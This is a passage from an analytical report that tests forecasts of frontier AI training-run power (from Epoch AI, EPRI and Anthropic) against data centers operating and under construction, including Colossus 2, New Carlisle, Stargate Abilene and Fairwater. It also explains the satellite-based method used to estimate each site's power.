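The 2024 study partly fills the gap on supply by examining limits on chip production, power and training data. It found that compute could grow 4x a year through 2030, which Epoch AI notes would require more than 5 GW. This finding concerns what is possible and gives little indication of whether developers will choose to spend the money.

In the web version of their supercomputer study, Pilz, Rahman and colleagues projected that a machine, rather than a training run, would need 9 GW in 2030. That is more than twice what annual doubling from Grok 3 would give, even though power for the leading machines grew no faster than 2.0x a year. Their figure is higher because they started from the 300 MW that Colossus needed after xAI doubled its size. They estimated that the 2030 machine would cost $200 billion and contain 2 million chips. They thought both were achievable,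 but noted that no existing industrial site uses anything like 9 GW.

Anthropic predicts by far the fastest growth. In 2025 it said that frontier training runs would need 5 GW by 2027, supplied by a network of clusters, and EPRI includes this prediction in its list of planned data centers. Reaching 5 GW by the end of 2027 from Grok 3's 110 MW would require growth of about 3.8x a year, faster than the top of EPRI's range, which reaches 2 GW by then. EPRI notes that Anthropic gave no concrete plan for building the clusters.

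## Checking the forecast against data centers being built

A gigawatt training run needs a gigawatt of working data centers, which companies have to start building at least a year ahead. The data centers under construction today therefore show whether the forecast for 2028 is achievable, and partly show whether the forecast for 2030 is.

### Putting sites and runs on the same basis

The capacity a company has announced, is building and has in operation can differ widely. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana could eventually reach 5 GW, according to a list of plans that EPRI published in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists it at 1,632 MW, due in 2028. None of the campus is operating yet, so it cannot host a training run today.

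Epoch ranks sites by IT power, the capacity available to chips, servers and other computing equipment, but the forecasts for training runs also include cooling and electrical losses. Epoch therefore multiplies IT power by the PUE at peak load to get facility power. Its default PUE is 1.2 for hyperscalers, the few companies, such as Google and Amazon, that run computing on a very large scale, and 1.4 for everyone else. So a site with 1,000 MW of IT power needs 1,200 or 1,400 MW in total.

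Epoch's site estimates are also up to 24% higher than its formula for training runs would give for the same chips, because they include more overhead. Adding that overhead raises the forecast for the largest run in late 2026 from 350–600 MW to as much as 430–740 MW.

### How Epoch AI estimates a site's power

A rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips uses over 100 kW, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Removing that much heat usually takes large outdoor equipment, which satellites can photograph.

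Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts count the cooling units in these images and estimate the capacity of each from its type, its size and the number of fans. They derived the relationship from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The calculation is then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and its model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 MW by standard conversions.

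Permits also list backup generators, whose combined capacity often matches the site's peak load, though less reliably at the largest new sites. The best evidence is a chip count, which Epoch multiplies by the server power per chip before adding 14% for other computing equipment.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) combines these methods to estimate the power of a Memphis site owned by SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. SpaceX's S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, describes three groups of chips with about 210, 220 and 400 MW of server power. Adding 14% to the total of 830 MW gives 946 MW, which was Epoch's estimate from June to early November 2026. The visible cooling equipment could support about 850 MW, and the power supply about 900 MW. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a separate profile of the Memphis sites, puts generating capacity for Colossus 2 at about 1,300 MW, close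 to the 1,324 MW of facility power implied by Epoch's estimate.

Epoch expects its estimate of a site's IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If the estimate is 1,000 MW, the true value is probably between roughly 700 and 1,400 MW. Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a larger error. Epoch once applied its cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The equipment turned out to be air-cooled condensers.

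The cooling method doesn't work everywhere. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) notes that the New Carlisle campus in Indiana has no external cooling equipment, so the estimate relies on filings, chip efficiency and outside reporting. Epoch found that New Carlisle would be the first site to reach 1 GW, but SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*.

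The dates when data centers will start operating are also uncertain. When Epoch AI sees a finished roof, it assumes fitting out the building will take another 150 days, or longer if the cooling or power equipment is still missing. It expects 80% of its estimated operating dates to be within six months of the true date.

### Sites operating in November 2026

On November 6, Epoch's three largest operating sites were:

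| Site | Chip owner | IT power | Factor | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 1.2 | 1,244 MW |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 1.4 | 1,324 MW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1.4 | 1,154 MW |

By the end of the month Epoch AI had raised Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, or about 1.7 GW for the whole facility.

Any of the three data centers could power a training run of the size forecast for late 2026. Such a run would use 30% to 64% of the capacity at Abilene, the smallest of the three. Even if Epoch had overestimated Abilene's facility power by a factor of 1.4, the site would still have 824 MW.

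This test is easy to pass, though. If the power for the largest run had tripled every year since Grok 3, it would now be about 780 MW, which would also fit at all three sites. The sites have enough power for the forecast to have come true, but we can't tell from this how much power any run has used.

No developer appears to have published the power or chip count of a frontier training run from 2026. The closest available figures are the chip counts in SpaceX's filing for clusters at Colossus 2. The first cluster has about 110,000 GB200 processors and would need about 335 MW with cooling and other overheads. The second has 110,000 of the newer GB300 processors and would need about 350 MW. The latest expansion has at least 220,000 GB300s and would need about 640 MW. Measured by total site power, a run on either of the first two clusters would fall short of the forecast range, and a run on the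 whole expansion would be within it. The filing doesn't link the clusters to particular models.

### Why a site is not a run

SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor. Even a company that has a site to itself can divide the chips between training, experiments and answering customers. Epoch AI also finds that data centers typically use an average of 60–80% of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance.

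Companies may deliberately build more capacity than a single training run needs. EPRI cites Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which could support one enormous training run when complete. Amazon could instead use the campus for smaller models or for customers if runs of that size prove unnecessary, or once the chips there are out of date.

Grok 3 is the best-documented case. When it came out, Colossus 1 had about 278 MW of IT power, while Epoch's figure for the training run was 110 MW. Treating the whole site as one run would have overstated the run's power by a factor of at least 2.5.

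### How fast the largest site is growing

If the largest training runs keep using a similar share of the power at the largest sites, the power of both should grow at similar rates. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the six records for single-site IT power between August 2024 and June 2026. The first was 237 MW at Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, and the last was 946 MW at Colossus 2. The record grew 2.3x a year (90% interval: 1.9x to 2.7x), doubling about every 10 months.

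That is slightly faster than the 2.1x a year for training runs, though the intervals overlap. In February 2025, Colossus 1 had 2.5 times the power used to train Grok 3. Colossus 2 now has 3.3 times the power predicted by doubling Grok 3's every year since then.

The fit uses only six points, and two of them are cases where New Carlisle exceeded its own earlier record. Epoch repeated the fit 10,000 times with random errors added to the power estimates and dates, and most of the resulting growth rates fell between 1.5x and 2.9x a year.

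According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3x a year. A similar test with random errors gave a range of 2.3x to 5.1x a year. Dividing the 3.3x growth in capacity by the 2.3x growth in power shows that computing capacity per watt grew about 1.4x a year, in line with the 40% yearly improvement in the efficiency of leading AI chips.

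### How earlier schedules turned out

The sites due in 2027 and 2028 are still projections, so the accuracy of past projections matters. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that five sites would reach 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026. The results below use the default conversion factors.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Result |
|---|---|---|
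| New Carlisle | January 2026 | Reached by March 23 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Reached by June 15 |
| Microsoft Fayetteville, now listed as Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, borderline | About 0.76 GW in late November |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | About 0.81 GW in late November |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | Reached by early November |

Two of the five data centers had reached 1 GW by the end of July, and three by early November. All three were late, but by less than the six months that Epoch allows for error in its dates. The Microsoft and Meta sites would both still be below 1 GW using a factor of 1.4.

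The reasons for the delays are only partly known. At Colossus 2, satellite images from January show that the cooling for the second cluster was almost complete, but Epoch didn't count that cluster as operating until April. The site still went from cleared land to 1 GW in under 16 months, though xAI had projected 12. xAI installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi to get electricity quickly.

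The estimated size of Fairwater Atlanta seems to have changed more than its schedule. Epoch's June 2026 data show no expansion there after that month. Prometheus does look late, since Epoch expected in June that it would have the computing capacity of about 1 million H100s by October, but it had the capacity of 770,000 at the end of November.

Some of the apparent progress at Abilene reflects better information rather than construction. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) records an increase from 421 to 618 MW of IT power on October 28 as a revision. Some of that capacity may have been running earlier.

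EPRI listed company plans in August 2025, and those with near-term dates have proved fairly accurate. Abilene was due to have 200 MW in 2025 and had about 300 MW of facility power by that December. It was due to have 1.2 GW in 2026 and had 1.15 GW by early November. New Carlisle was due to have 450 MW in 2025 and passed 700 MW before the end of the year. xAI's plan for a gigawatt site in Memphis, which had no date, became Colossus 2.

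Two larger plans changed. EPRI listed the Wisconsin site at 1.5 GW in 2027, but warned that Microsoft had paused construction of the later phases in January 2025. The first phase was running by April 2026, a month later than Epoch had forecast. Epoch has moved its estimated completion date from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028.

OpenAI and Microsoft had also discussed a single campus that would reach 5 GW by 2030, but EPRI noted that Microsoft might have withdrawn. OpenAI now uses the project's name, Stargate, for a group of sites with other partners. In April 2026 Epoch AI projected that Abilene and six other US sites would together exceed 9 GW by 2029.

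### Planned sites and the forecasts for 2028 and 2030

The five largest sites that Epoch tracks, ranked by planned IT power, are:

| Site | Planned IT power | Planned facility power | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2.7 GW | 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2.3 GW | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2.5 GW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 MW | 2.0 GW | 2028 |
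| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2.1 GW | 2027 |

EPRI's forecast for the start of 2028 is 1–2 GW for a single training run. Colossus 2, at about 1.7 GW, is already within that range, and its next expansion is due in February 2027. Even a delay of several months would leave time to train a model there for release in early 2028, though its owner might not give most of the site to one run.

The low end of the forecast for 2030 is 4 GW, and no tracked site is due to reach that. The largest, Fairwater Wisconsin, would have about two-thirds as much. Fairwater also falls short of Epoch's trend in single-site records, which would reach about 4.6 GW of IT power by May 2028, roughly twice what Fairwater is due to have by then. Growth across the projected records slows to 1.5x a year.

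This is weak evidence of a slowdown, as Epoch cautions. Epoch includes a planned site only if construction has started and completion looks likely, so in practice its data cover only the next two or three years. Epoch AI (2025) found that a gigawatt-scale data center can take two years or less to build. Among the sites in its November 2025 data, the time from the start of construction to reaching 1 GW ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. A company could therefore start building a site in 2027 and use it for a training run in 2029.

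The sites on the list could also change. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* satellite page showed that the land for 14 of the site's 32 buildings was still bare when New Carlisle had 910 MW of IT power.

The power capacity of the largest site would have to grow about 1.4x a year after Fairwater's completion to reach 4 GW by mid-2029, in time to train a model for release at the start of 2030. That is less than the slower rate of 1.5x. Reaching the forecast's median of 9.5 GW would take growth of 3.0x a year, and reaching 16 GW would take 4.8x, both faster than the 2.3x rate since 2024. A single site could therefore plausibly supply the low end of the range, if one training run can use all of the site's power, but the middle and top probably require several sites.

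### Training across several sites

Google has already trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centers in different metropolitan areas, and EPRI reports that Google has built training clusters spanning 15 to 50 miles. The sites have to exchange updates often enough to keep their copies of the model consistent. Longer distances add delay and require more fiber-optic cable, but EPRI concludes that sites thousands of miles apart could in principle stay synchronized.

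In October 2025, Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov of Epoch AI outlined a 10 GW training run spread across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometers. Each site would need an average of about 830 MW, less than any of the three largest sites has today. Sevilla and Troynikov thought developers would probably expand individual sites to several gigawatts before adopting this approach. In June 2026, Epoch said that clusters linking several campuses were still uncommon and had been demonstrated only below frontier scale.

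Linking sites would make the 4 GW threshold much easier to reach. If OpenAI completes the planned Stargate sites and connects them well enough, a 4 GW run would use less than half of their combined power. OpenAI would still have to pay for all the chips and take them away from other work for months.
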